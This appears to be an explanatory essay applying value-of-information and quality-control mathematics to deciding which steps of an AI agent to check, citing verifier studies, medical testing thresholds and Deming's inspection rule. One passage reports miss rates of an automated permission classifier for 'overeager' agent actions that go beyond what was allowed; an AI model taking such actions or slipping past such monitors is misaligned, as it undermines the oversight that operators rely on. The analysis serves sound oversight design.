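# When to check an AI agent's steps: value-of-information models of selective and uniform checking

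## The choice between checking every step, some steps and none

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message, and receives the result of each step before producing the next. Any step can be wrong, and whoever uses the agent can check every step, some steps or none. Checking takes money, computing time or a reviewer's attention, while an unnoticed error can cause damage. Value-of-information models are used to measure these losses on one scale and find the policy with the lowest average loss. The mathematics comes from decision theory of the 1960s and from industrial quality control, where engineers have studied since the 1940s whether to inspect all, some or none of the items in a batch.

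### A run of steps, and ways to check one

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) represents a coding agent's run as a task followed by alternating actions and observations. An action might be a shell command, a file edit or a test, and the observation is what the computer returns. A step is one such action or intermediate result that can be right or wrong and that someone can check on its own. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the model MiniMax-M2.7 took about 46 steps per task and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 42.

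In one of their runs, an agent worked on cookiecutter, an open-source tool. One of its functions must tell from a web address whether a code repository uses Git or Mercurial, two systems for tracking versions of files, but it was labelling two Mercurial addresses as Git. The agent listed the project's files, opened the one containing the function, reproduced the fault, searched for existing tests, read them, and read the definition of the relevant error message. Those six steps changed nothing and could do little harm. The seventh step could do more, since its five candidates included two edits that overwrote the whole file. Both edits look like progress, but both are wrong. Edit A corrects both addresses but still labels any unrecognisable address as Git, where the project's tests require an error. Edit B raises the error but also rejects an ordinary GitHub address that lacks the ending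 ".git", which the tests require the function to accept.

A check uses time or other resources to examine a step and produces a verdict that someone acts on, either by accepting the step or by rejecting and reworking it. The most mechanical kind is a unit test, a small program that runs a piece of code on a known case and compares the result with the right answer. Cookiecutter's existing tests include the cases that edits A and B get wrong, so running them after either edit would expose the fault. Someone or something has to write and run a test, but Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) point out in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that this is typically less of a burden than running buggy code.

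A check can also be done by a verifier, a language model that reads a step and scores it. Zou and colleagues tried three verifier set-ups on the cookiecutter run. A verifier that saw only the text of the candidate actions gave its top score, 0.74, to edit A. A verifier that also saw the result of executing each action gave 0.89 to edit B. Only the third, which wrote a checklist of behaviour to preserve before it scored the actions, gave both edits low scores (0.33 and 0.26) and ranked a harmless re-run of the two reported addresses first. One case can't give an error rate, but it shows that a verifier can pass a wrong step that looks plausible.

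A person can also check an agent's steps by approving or rejecting them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows in which the agent can ask the user to approve a proposed action, but can read logs and documentation without approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The 3% could mean that reviewers are inattentive or that very few requests deserve rejection. Distinguishing between these explanations requires separate measurements of how often steps are wrong and how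 often reviewers notice.

### The quantities

An office that sends out invoices faces the same problem on a small scale. A colleague can check each invoice by rereading it before it goes out. To decide which invoices the colleague should reread, the office can use a screen, a signal that takes little effort to compute for every invoice. Here the screen is a spreadsheet rule that highlights any amount far from what the customer usually pays. The last column of the table describes an agent's run in the same terms. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the run length, which is close to what Zou and colleagues measured.

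| Quantity | Meaning | With invoices | Agent's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps (n) | Steps in one run | Fifty invoices | 50 |
| Error rate (p) | Probability that a step is wrong before any check | One invoice in fifty has a wrong amount | 0.02 |
| Check cost (c) | Price of one check | The colleague's few minutes | 1 |
| Catch rate (s) | Probability that a check rejects a wrong step | The colleague spots four wrong amounts in five | 0.8 |
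| False-alarm rate (f) | Probability that a check rejects a correct step | The colleague queries one correct invoice in twenty | 0.05 |
| Escape cost (L) | Loss when a wrong step goes undetected | A refund, an apology, perhaps a lost customer | 100 |
| Repair cost (r) | Cost of fixing a wrong step that a check caught | Working out and typing the right amount | 5 |
| False-alarm cost (a) | Cost of needlessly reworking a correct step | Going back through the order and finding nothing amiss | 5 |
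| Screen hit rate (h) | Share of wrong steps that the screen flags | The rule highlights seven wrong invoices in ten | 0.7 |
| False-flag rate (g) | Share of correct steps that the screen flags | The rule highlights one correct invoice in ten | 0.1 |
| Screen cost (k) | Price of the screen per step | Applying the rule to one invoice | 0.05 |

All costs are measured relative to the cost of one check, so L = 100 means that an undetected error costs as much as 100 checks. The escape cost applies whenever a wrong step gets through, either because nobody checked it or because the check missed the error.

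L, the loss from an error, depends on what the step does and can vary even when every sign of doubt stays the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, describe an agent that stored a delivery address sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. If the parcel contains routine printed documents, rechecking the address is more trouble than the occasional mistake. If the contents are valuable, the agent should confirm the address first. In an experiment, they held the action and the stored evidence fixed and rescaled only L. Their system verified 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases.

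### Screens and checks

Screens and checks are easy to confuse because each has a true-positive and a false-positive rate, but their errors have different consequences. When a screen flags a correct step, it triggers an unnecessary check, which uses 1 unit in the example and will usually clear the step. When a check rejects a correct step, somebody reworks it unnecessarily, which uses 5 units. A wrong step is caught only if the screen flags it and the check then rejects it. Out of 100 wrong steps, the screen flags 70 and the check rejects 56 of those, assuming that it is as good at catching flagged errors as any others. The remaining 44 escape, 30 because they were never checked and 14 because the check missed them.

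Anthropic's automatic replacement for permission prompts has two stages of this sort. According to gu-log (2026), which summarises the company's figures, the fast first stage has a false-positive rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real tool calls and misses 6.6% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than it should. The full pipeline has a false-positive rate of 0.4% but misses 17% of overeager actions. The first stage's false-positive rate is therefore about twenty times the rate at which the whole system blocks harmless actions. If the second stage examines only what the first has flagged, it clears about 95% of the false flags but wrongly lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that reach it. The miss rates are rough because they rest on only 52 examples.

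The same program can both screen and check steps. Zou and colleagues use a single small model first as a "gate", which scores the agent's proposed action. If the score falls below a threshold, the model acts as a "selector", which ranks several alternative actions and picks the best one. Because the selector compares actions instead of accepting or rejecting a single step, their results do not translate directly into values of s and f.

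### What an observation is worth

Ronald Howard set out information value theory in 1966. Its central principle is that an observation has value only if it can change what someone does next. *The Value of Information in War* illustrates the theory with a person deciding whether to buy an umbrella. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so the expected loss without an umbrella is $50.

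Suppose the umbrella costs 20 dollars and keeps the suit dry. Without a forecast, the person should buy it, since 20 dollars is less than the expected loss of 50. With a perfect forecast, the person would buy it only when rain is coming, one day in ten, at an average cost of 2 dollars. The forecast is therefore worth 18 dollars, and if the forecaster charges 5, the person is 13 dollars better off. If the umbrella instead costs 600 dollars, nobody should buy it to protect a 500-dollar suit. The same perfect forecast is then worth nothing, even though it removes all doubt about the weather, because it can't change the decision.

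In general:

value of information = (lowest expected cost without the observation) − (lowest expected cost with it) − (price of the observation).

*Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) applies the same structure to an agent that can spend resources on a verification. It emphasizes that the agent does the calculation before seeing the result, so the agent must average over all possible results.

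Wang and colleagues prove that the value of a check is never above zero if it is measured by how far the check reduces the risk of the step as it stands. In the umbrella example, a forecast of rain raises the expected loss from 50 dollars to 500 for someone who will go out without an umbrella regardless, and a forecast of dry weather lowers it to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, these losses still average 50 dollars, so the forecast's only net effect is the forecaster's fee. A check on an agent likewise brings no benefit if its verdict goes into a log that nobody acts on before the damage is done.

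Stanford University's teaching slide *Value-of-Information* states that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off. This holds because the decision-maker can always ignore it. A checking policy that requires someone to rework every rejected step removes that option, so a check with enough false alarms can do net harm even if it is free.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on uncertainty as well as expense. Ding and colleagues study a game in which one of several boxes holds a prize, and the player can either guess or first give up a fraction of the prize to look inside a box. They compare looking to writing a unit test and guessing to fixing a suspected bug without testing first. With two boxes and a 10% fee, looking inside one reveals where the prize is and guarantees the player 0.9 of it, so a player who is 70% sure of a box should look, but one who is 95% sure should guess.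 For an agent's steps, the corresponding boundary is a break-even error rate, below which a check uses more resources than it saves.

### The policies and their yardstick

Someone running an agent can check no steps, every step, a share of steps chosen at random or at fixed intervals, or only the steps that a screen or rule picks out. The last policy is selective checking. The second and third are uniform checking, because neither depends on what the steps look like. Under the conditions of the all-or-none rule from quality-control theory, uniformly checking only a share of the steps is never cheaper than the better of the two extremes, checking every step or checking none.

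Zou and colleagues compared versions of all four on the 500 repair tasks. Without verification, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of them. Verifying every step, with five candidate actions each time, gave 76.0% and used 2.32 times as much computing. Verifying every fifth step gave 75.0% with 1.39 times as much. Verifying only the closing phase, in which the agent declares the work finished, gave 76.6% with 1.29 times as much, not counting the computing needed to identify that phase. The success rates are too close to rank, because each verified setting had a single run and the unverified runs varied by about 1.4 points, but the amounts of computing clearly differ. Even exact figures would not settle whether an extra point of success justifies 29% more computing, because success and computing are measured in different units.

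Comparing policies by total expected cost per run removes that difficulty. This total combines, in one unit, the costs of screening, checking, repairs and false alarms with the losses from undetected errors. The best policy has the lowest total.

With no checking, only the losses remain. In the example they come to

n × p × L = 50 × 0.02 × 100 = 100.

Any other policy is worth using only if its average loss is below 100. The 100 is an average over unequal runs. About 36% contain no error and lose nothing, 37% contain one and lose 100, and the other 26% or so contain two or more and lose at least 200.

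This calculation rests on two simplifying assumptions. One is that two escaped errors cause twice the loss of one. That is reasonable for invoices, but a single error may make a whole software repair fail, and a second error then adds no further loss. If only the first escaped error caused a loss, the expected loss without checking would be about 64 instead of 100.

The other assumption is that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds of a mistake at any other. Zou and colleagues describe four runs on astropy, a Python library for astronomy, in which this assumption fails. In all four, the agent found a working repair and the reported examples passed. In two of them, it then removed a generated file from its submission while tidying up, and the submitted repair failed. Removing the file did harm only because earlier steps had made it part of the repair.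 This kind of dependence doesn't necessarily change the figure of 100, because the expected number of errors is n × p whether or not errors cluster. But it does change how much a check can save, because an error found at one step is evidence about the steps around it.

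## Work out whether one check is worth its cost

Consider a single step, leaving aside the steps around it. If nobody checks it, it is wrong with probability p and then costs L, so the expected loss is p·L, which is 2 in the running example. With a check, the costs are different. The check itself costs c whatever it finds. If the step is wrong, the check rejects it with probability s and someone repairs it for r. With probability 1 − s the error escapes and costs L. If the step is correct, the check still rejects it with probability f, and the needless rework costs a. The expected cost with a check is therefore

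c + p·[s·r + (1 − s)·L] + (1 − p)·f·a.

Subtracting this from p·L gives the net value of the check:

V = p·s·(L − r) − (1 − p)·f·a − c.

The term p·s·(L − r) is the expected saving from caught errors. The check catches an error on 1.6% of steps, and each catch saves 95 (the loss of 100 minus the repair cost of 5), so the term equals 1.52. Subtracting 0.98 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.245 for false alarms and 1 for the check itself leaves V = 0.275.

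Only about one check in 62 catches an error, so a reviewer who finds no errors in fifty steps has learned very little about whether checking is worthwhile. Most rejections are also mistaken, since out of 1,000 checked steps the check rejects 16 that are wrong and 49 that are fine. Checking is still worthwhile because a missed error costs twenty times as much as a needless rework.

Setting V to zero and solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

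p* = (c + f·a) / (s·(L − r) + f·a) = 1.25 / 76.25 ≈ 0.0164.

The check is worth making if more than about 1.6% of steps (one in 61) are wrong. The example's error rate of 2% is only slightly above this threshold, p*. At 1.5%, the same check would lose 0.11 on average, and at 5% it would gain 2.56. If the check were free, p* would fall to 0.33% but not to zero, because the check would still raise false alarms.

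### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the effect of halving and doubling each input while holding the others fixed. Its last column gives the value at which a check is no longer worthwhile when p is 0.02.

| Input | Example | p* if halved | p* if doubled | Check stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape cost (L) | 100 | 3.45% | 0.80% | below 82.8 |
| Catch rate (s) | 0.8 | 3.27% | 1.31% at the maximum, s = 1 | below 0.655 |
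| Check cost (c) | 1 | 0.98% | 2.95% | above 1.275 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 0.05 | 1.48% | 1.96% | above 0.106 |
| False-alarm cost (a) | 5 | 1.48% | 1.96% | above 10.6 |
| Repair cost (r) | 5 | 1.60% | 1.73% | above 22.2 |

The escape cost moves p* most, closely followed by the catch rate and then the check cost. The repair cost hardly matters. L is unfortunately also the input that people are least likely to agree on. One way round this is to solve for L instead of p, as *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) does when it compares different harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and controls what it can do. In the present notation the break-even escape cost is

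L* = r + (c + (1 − p)·f·a) / (p·s) ≈ 82.8.

A team then only has to judge whether an escaped error costs more than about 83 checks, which is easier than estimating its exact cost.

The ranking is different for someone who can adjust the check one percentage point at a time. In *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, Allenbrand (2026) derives the value of a small improvement in a test's accuracy. Applied to the example, the derivation gives a value of p·(L − r)/100 = 0.019 per check for raising the catch rate by one point, and (1 − p)·a/100 = 0.049 for lowering the false-alarm rate by one point. A point of false-alarm rate affects many more steps than a point of catch rate because it applies to the 98% of steps that are correct.

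False alarms can also dominate the calculation if each has a high cost. If a were 50, perhaps because each rejection halts a long job, the check would lose 1.93 at p = 0.02, and it would still lose value if running it cost nothing. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives a reason to expect a low false-alarm cost when the check comes before the action. It describes a program that admits or refuses an agent's action before anything runs. After a mistaken refusal the agent can retry, whereas the damage from a bad action may be permanent. But the program checks only whether the action as written is valid and unambiguous, not whether the intended change is right. Its catch rate for all errors therefore can't exceed the share of errors that make an action invalid or ambiguous. If that share were 40%, p* would be at least 3% at the example's other values, and the check would not be worth its cost.

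### The mistake of holding the action fixed

Wang and colleagues proved that a check never scores above zero if the score is the reduction in risk for a fixed action, as the umbrella example illustrated. The same happens in the running example. Out of 1,000 steps, 20 are wrong. The check rejects 65 steps, including 16 of the wrong ones, and passes 935, including the other 4. A rejected step is wrong with probability 24.6% and has an expected loss of 24.6 if the agent goes ahead anyway. For a step that passes, the probability is 0.43% and the expected loss is 0.43. The average loss over all 1,000 steps is still 2, because the agent goes ahead with every step and the check prevents none of the 20 errors. The score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1.

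Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, guarantees this result for any check. If p_o is the probability of an error after verdict o, then

Σ Pr(o)·p_o·L = p·L,

since the revised probabilities always average back to the original one. The only conditions are that the agent revises its beliefs correctly and that checking does not itself change anything in the world. A planner that used this score, and checked only while some check had a positive score, would never check anything.

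Looking only at the steps that pass can also lead to the opposite mistake. Their expected loss falls from 2 to 0.43, which would make the net gain 0.57 after subtracting the cost of the check. This is about twice the true figure, because it leaves out what happens to the 65 rejected steps.

The correct calculation lets the action depend on the verdict. Reworking a rejected step costs 5, whereas letting it through costs 24.6 on average. Reworking therefore saves 19.6 on 6.5% of steps, or 1.275 per check. Subtracting the check's own cost of 1 leaves 0.275, which matches V.

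Allenbrand proves Howard's principle from the shape of the cost curve. For any single action, the expected cost plotted against p is a straight line. Always choosing the action with the lowest expected cost gives a roof-shaped curve made of the lowest line at each p, with a kink wherever the best action changes. If both verdicts leave p on the same side of every kink, the average expected cost is the same as without the check, and the information is worth nothing. If they put p on opposite sides of a kink, the average is lower and the information has value. In the running example, accepting a step costs 100p and reworking it costs 5, so the kink is at 5%. The two verdicts put p at 0.43% and 24.6%, on opposite sides of the kink.

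### When the agent can also decline

So far, a rejected step has led to a repair. Sometimes nobody can repair the step in time, and the only alternative to taking it is not to act. Wang and colleagues model an agent that can proceed, verify first, or decline. Declining has its own cost, d, because the task then goes undone or a person has to take it over. We assume that d is 20, let L vary, and keep the other figures from the running example.

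The agent needs the probability of an error after each verdict:

after a pass: p·(1 − s) / [p·(1 − s) + (1 − p)·(1 − f)] = 0.004 / 0.935 ≈ 0.0043

after a rejection: p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·f] = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 0.246

Wang and colleagues state these formulas for a verifier that is equally reliable on right and wrong premises, so that f = 1 − s. Their argument also holds for any check that rejects wrong steps more often than correct ones. After each verdict, the agent compares the remaining risk with d and chooses the option with the lower expected cost. The table gives the expected costs at three levels of L.

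| Loss if wrong (L) | Proceed | Check, then decide | Decline | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2.7 | 20 | Proceed |
| 1,000 | 20 | 6.3 | 20 | Check |
| 10,000 | 200 | 21 | 20 | Decline |

At L = 100 the check is no longer worth making, because a rejection now costs 20 instead of 5. At L = 1,000 it saves 13.7. The check is most valuable at this level because proceeding and declining cost the same. At L = 10,000 the check is again not worth making, because a step that passes still has an expected loss of 43. That is more than the cost of declining, so the agent would decline whatever the verdict.

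Setting the costs equal gives the exact boundaries. Below L = 81, even a free check is worthless because the agent would go ahead despite a rejection. Between 81 and 144, the check has some value, but less than its cost. From 144 to 4,425 the agent should check, and above 4,425 it should decline without checking. Above 4,675, even a free check would be worthless because the agent would decline even after a pass.

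The agent should stop checking when the stakes are highest because the check misses one error in five, and at very high stakes that remaining risk is unacceptable. Halving the miss rate to 10% would roughly double the upper boundary, to 8,830. With a check that never misses an error and never raises a false alarm, the boundary disappears, provided that the check costs less than (1 − p)·d, here 19.6. A policy for irreversible actions should therefore let the agent decline at once, without running checks that can't change the outcome.

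### Two checks that are worthless alone

The result for L = 10,000 assumes that the agent can buy only one check. Suppose it can buy a second at the same price, with the same error rates and with mistakes independent of the first check's. The agent runs the second check only if the step passes the first, and declines if either check rejects the step. After two passes, the probability of an error is 0.09% and the expected loss is 9, which is low enough to proceed. On average, the checks cost 1.9, declining costs 2.3 and errors that both checks miss cost 8, for a total of 12.2. This is 7.8 less than the cost of declining immediately, whereas buying only one check costs 1 more than declining immediately.

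A second check helps only if it can catch errors the first one missed. Running the same verifier again, with the same blind spots, would use more resources and miss the same errors.

A program that values checks one at a time will miss pairs of checks that are useful only together. Wang and colleagues therefore add a two-step score, which values a first check by assuming the agent may run one more after seeing the result. Their system uses this score only if no single check looks worthwhile. In one development setting, adding the score raised the share of safe actions that went ahead from 17% to 100%. The score takes more computation because the program has to consider pairs of checks, and it can still miss three checks that are useful only as a set.

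*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses an extreme case in which two signals are each worth nothing alone but together reveal the answer. For a coding agent, an equivalent would be a step that is wrong exactly when the installed version of a library differs from the version the code was written for. If each is independently one of the same two equally likely versions, learning only one leaves the chance of an error at 50%, but learning both shows whether the step is wrong. Economists call such signals complements, and call signals substitutes if each makes the other less valuable.

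Two signals can be substitutes for one decision and complements for another. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows this with two reports that both fully answer one question and each contain half the answer to another. One report is enough if the decision depends on the first question, but neither is useful alone if it depends on the second. The relationship between the two checks on the agent changes similarly with the stakes. At L = 1,000, one check saves 13.7 and adding the other saves only 1.3 more, so they are substitutes. At L = 10,000, they are complements.

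Pairs of checks can also help by reducing false alarms. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) studies two blood markers for prostate cancer, where a doctor orders the second only if the first is positive and intervenes only if both are positive. Compared with the first marker alone, the pair detects slightly fewer cancers (46% instead of 51%) but cuts the false-positive rate from 22% to 13%. If the doctor would intervene without testing at a 26% probability of cancer, the pair is worth using from a probability of 12%. By the same formulas, neither marker alone is worth using below about 15%. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which Böttcher and Felder acknowledge may not hold in practice.

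The same thing happens in the running example when false alarms cost 50. A single check loses 1.93, while reworking a step only when two independent checks both reject it gains 0.03. The pair catches only 64% of errors but cuts false alarms from 5% of correct steps to 0.25%.

### Testing thresholds in medicine

Doctors use much the same arithmetic to decide whether to test a patient. Böttcher and Felder trace an early version to Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1884 valued tornado forecasts by the profit from correct warnings minus the loss from false ones. His calculation is the same as V, except that it leaves out the cost of the check.

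The standard medical version comes from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They divide the probability of disease into three zones. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result.

Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, sets out the algebra with three costs: B for failing to treat a sick patient, C for treating a healthy one, and T for the test. Replacing B with L − r, C with a and T with c turns his lower threshold into p*. His upper threshold becomes

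((1 − f)·a − c) / ((1 − s)·(L − r) + (1 − f)·a) = 3.75 / 23.75 ≈ 0.158.

In the running example, an agent's operator should accept steps with an error rate below 1.6%, check those between 1.6% and 15.8%, and rework the rest without checking. The upper figure is less certain than the lower one because it holds only if reworking an unchecked step fixes an error as reliably as reworking it after a check has found the fault. That is plausible if a stronger model redoes the whole step, but less so if someone has to search for an unknown bug.

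Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, works through a case in which a perfectly accurate but dangerous test is available for a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Without treatment, 10% of patients with a clot die, and with treatment 2% do. Treatment also kills 1% of patients who have no clot. The test, an X-ray of the veins, kills 0.2%. If no test is available, the doctor should treat when the probability of a clot, p, exceeds 11.1%, because treatment lowers mortality by 8 percentage points in patients with a clot and raises it by 1 point in those without. If the test is available, it is worth its risk only when p is between 2.5% and 80%. At the lower threshold, the risk of the test equals the expected benefit of treating a clot (8% × p = 0.2%). At the upper one, it equals the expected harm of treating a patient who has no clot (1% × (1 − p) = 0.2%). Even though the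 test is never wrong, the doctor should therefore neither test nor treat below 2.5%, and should treat without testing above 80%.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives an example in which the probability of disease is already above the upper threshold. A man with typical angina, which is chest pain brought on by exertion, has a 90% probability of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so neither result changes what they do.

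These thresholds are for a test with fixed accuracy. But many tests, such as verifier models, produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which it counts as a rejection. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) shows that the best cut-off depends on the probability of disease and that ignoring this makes the testing zone too narrow. If a stricter cut-off lowered the catch rate to 0.7 and the false-alarm rate to 0.01, the break-even error rate would fall from 1.64% to 1.58%. At an error rate of 1.6%, the check would be worth its cost only with the stricter cut-off. At an error rate of 10%, the original cut-off is better.

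Doctors' own thresholds are often far from the calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review of studies on tuberculosis, found that calculations put the threshold for treatment at around a 2–3% probability of TB, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. The doctors' estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to arise when they combine the risks into one threshold. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may feel worse about a death their treatment causes than about one it could have prevented, and that the formula may omit relevant factors, such as pressure on scarce resources. Similarly, if a team's instinct about checking differs greatly from p*, either the instinct or the formula could be wrong, and the team should look for a missing cost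 before overruling either one.

Doctors can also choose the wrong patients to test. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attack with a machine-learning model's predictions of each patient's risk. The doctors tested patients whose risk was predictably too low for them to benefit, and tested too few of those whose risk was predictably high. Raising or lowering the overall testing rate would correct one of these errors but make the other worse.

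## If all steps look alike, check all or none

If nothing distinguishes the 50 steps of a run before a check, V, the value of checking one step, is the same for all of them, so if one check is worth making, the other 49 are too. Manufacturers face the same choice with deliveries of parts, and the American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave them a rule for it in his book *Out of the Crisis*.

### Deming's rule

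SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule with Deming's own examples. Suppose inspecting one part costs k1, and repairing a finished product that contains a defective part costs k2. The manufacturer should inspect every part if the fraction of defective parts is above k1/k2, and none if it is below.

In one example, a television maker pays $0.30 to test an integrated circuit and $30 to dismantle and repair a set containing a bad one. The break-even fraction is 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits are defective. The company was testing every circuit, which wasted almost $0.30 per circuit, or nearly $18 per 60-circuit television. In another example, a department store pays $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake that gets through. The break-even fraction is 0.05%, so the store should check every transaction even though only 0.1% contain mistakes.

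Deming's ratio is p* for a perfect check (s = 1 and f = 0), where the formula reduces to c/(L − r). The inspection cost k1 is c, and k2 is L − r, because the manufacturer needs a replacement part whether the defect is found early or late, so that cost cancels out. In the running example, the ratio is 1/95, or 1.05%, compared with 1.64% for the check that misses one error in five and raises false alarms. Applying the ratio to an imperfect check therefore leads to checking too often. At an error rate of 1.3%, it would mean checking every step, which would lose about 13 per run.

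The rule assumes that the factory tests every finished product, and that a product fails the test exactly when the part is defective. Every defect then leads to a repair bill, so k2 is easy to measure. But an agent's errors may surface weeks later or never. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but points out that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

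### Statistical control

The rule also requires the process making the parts to be in statistical control, which Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, defines as "a state of randomness". Defects still occur, but like beads drawn blindly from a well-mixed bowl, and at about the same rate tomorrow as today. Deming regards this as an achievement, since most manufacturing processes start out with special causes of trouble that somebody has to find and remove one at a time.

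Deming tests whether chance alone explains the differences between workers, using the records of 150 lorry drivers. They made 617 mistakes in a year, such as leaving a carton behind, an average of 4.1 per driver. If chance alone had distributed the mistakes, probably none of the drivers would have made 12 or more, but seven did, and they accounted for 18% of the total. Deming advised the company to find out whether these seven had harder routes or drove more miles before criticising them, and it turned out that they did.

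The same test works on an agent's runs. With 50 independent steps and an error rate of 2%, about 18 runs in 1,000 should contain four or more errors. If a team finds 60 such runs in 1,000, either some runs are harder than others or one mistake leads to another. Runs of very different lengths need separate counts, for the same reason that drivers with very different mileages do.

Papadakis, a specialist in inspection technology, compared the rule with manufacturing practice in 1985. He treated statistical control as a strict condition, so control charts had to monitor the process continuously, and no batch made while it was out of control could reach the inspection station. In the cases he analysed, practice followed the rule, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming wanted to improve the process until full inspection could stop. In several cases that had not happened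 after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

*Justification of Nondestructive Testing* (Genov, Genov and Antonov, 2012) relaxes the condition for processes that can't be brought under control, or only very slowly. That seems reasonable if the average defect rate holds steady. It would be poorly justified for an agent whose underlying model changes every few months, because last quarter's error rate may be a poor guide to the new model's.

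### Why checking a random share is never best

Papadakis's cases show that full inspection can pay, but it takes a proof to show that nothing in between would have paid better. Suppose someone checks each step with probability q, chosen at random. A checked step costs V less on average than an unchecked one, so the expected cost of a run is

n·p·L − q·n·V.

The cost is a straight-line function of q, so no share between 0 and 1 can have a lower cost than both q = 0 and q = 1. The cost is lowest at q = 1 if V is positive and at q = 0 if V is negative. If V is zero, the cost is the same for every share.

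The table shows this calculation for randomly checking 20% of steps, an average of ten checks per run. The first five rows use the example's error rate of 2%, and the last row shows the total for an error rate of 1.5%.

| Expected cost per run | Check none | Check 20% | Check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Repairs | 0 | 0.80 | 4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 2.45 | 12.25 |
| Undetected errors | 100 | 84 | 20 |
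| **Total at p = 2%** | 100 | 97.25 | 86.25 |
| **Total at p = 1.5%** | 75 | 76.06 | 80.31 |

Checking 20% of the steps gives 20% of the saving from checking them all when checking is worthwhile, and 20% of the loss when it isn't. Choosing every fifth step doesn't change the expected result, because a step's position is unrelated to whether it is wrong.

Baudin's figures for a very good supplier show the same proportionality between parts inspected and risk removed. The supplier has delivered a million parts, three of them defective, and now sends 1,000 a day. Without inspection, a day's delivery has about a 0.4% chance of containing a defective part. If a sample of 260 parts has no defects, the chance for the rest falls to 0.3%. A defect-free sample of 510, about half the delivery, lowers it to 0.2%, and one of 760 lowers it to 0.1%.

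Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, find a similar structure for language models. Their system gives each answer a score that takes little effort to produce, and it can also send the answer to a verifier that takes much more, such as a person. If the score is calibrated, so that answers scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time, the best policy chooses the option with the lowest expected loss at each score: accept the answer, reject it, or send it to the verifier. When every answer has the same score, the same option is best for all of them, which gives the all-or-none rule with rejection added. Kiyani and colleagues note that such a score can be perfectly calibrated. In the running example, a score of 98% for every step would be correct on average but wouldn't help choose which steps to check.

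### Plans that react to what they find

Inspectors have traditionally used acceptance sampling, which is more flexible than checking a random share. They test a few items from a batch and use the results to decide what to do with the rest. Quality-control statisticians have proved that this flexibility doesn't help if the items are independent and identically distributed and the total cost is a sum of costs determined in the same way for each item. The theorem covers a wide class of inspection plans and allows for inspectors who make mistakes, provided that the mistakes are independent too.

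If errors are independent, the verdicts on steps 1 to 29 don't change the probability p that step 30 is wrong, so checking step 30 is worth V whatever those verdicts were. A plan that makes M checks on average therefore saves M·V on average, even if it uses earlier results to choose which steps to check. Since M can range from 0 to n, the best plan is to check every step if V is positive and none if V is negative. The verifier's own mistakes don't change this result, because V already accounts for them through s and f.

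A plan could check the first ten steps, then check the other 40 only if it had rejected at least one. Since a check rejects 6.5% of steps, the chance of at least one rejection in ten is 49%, and the plan makes 29.6 checks on average. Each check saves an average of 0.275, so the plan saves 8.1 per run. Its total cost is 91.9, compared with 100 for checking nothing and 86.25 for checking everything. The rejections that trigger the extra checks are mostly false alarms, and even a genuine error at step 4 doesn't change the chance of an error at step 40.

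### When nobody knows the error rate

Deming's rule compares k1/k2 with the error rate p, which nobody knows exactly. This uncertainty alone doesn't justify checking only some of the steps. Suppose the error rate is equally likely to be 1.5% or 2%. Because V rises in a straight line with p, only the average of 1.75% matters. That average is above p*, so checking every step is still best on average.

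Checking only some of the steps does make sense for someone who would accept a slightly higher average cost to limit the worst case. Checking about 72% of them keeps the expected cost within 3.8 per run of the better of checking all or none, whichever error rate is true. Checking all of them could cost 5.3 too much, and checking none 13.75 too much.

The objection is stronger when checking one step gives information about later ones, as it does if all steps share one unknown error rate. The steps are then no longer independent for the person making the decision, so the theorem doesn't apply. How much can be learned from a few checks depends on how much is already known. Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next delivery will be free of defects as (c + 1)/(L + 2), where, in this formula only, c is the number of defect-free deliveries among L so far.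 The estimate starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one clean delivery, and reaches 99.9% after a thousand, when one more delivery hardly changes it. Sampling is therefore worth much more for a newly installed agent than for one with a long and stable record.

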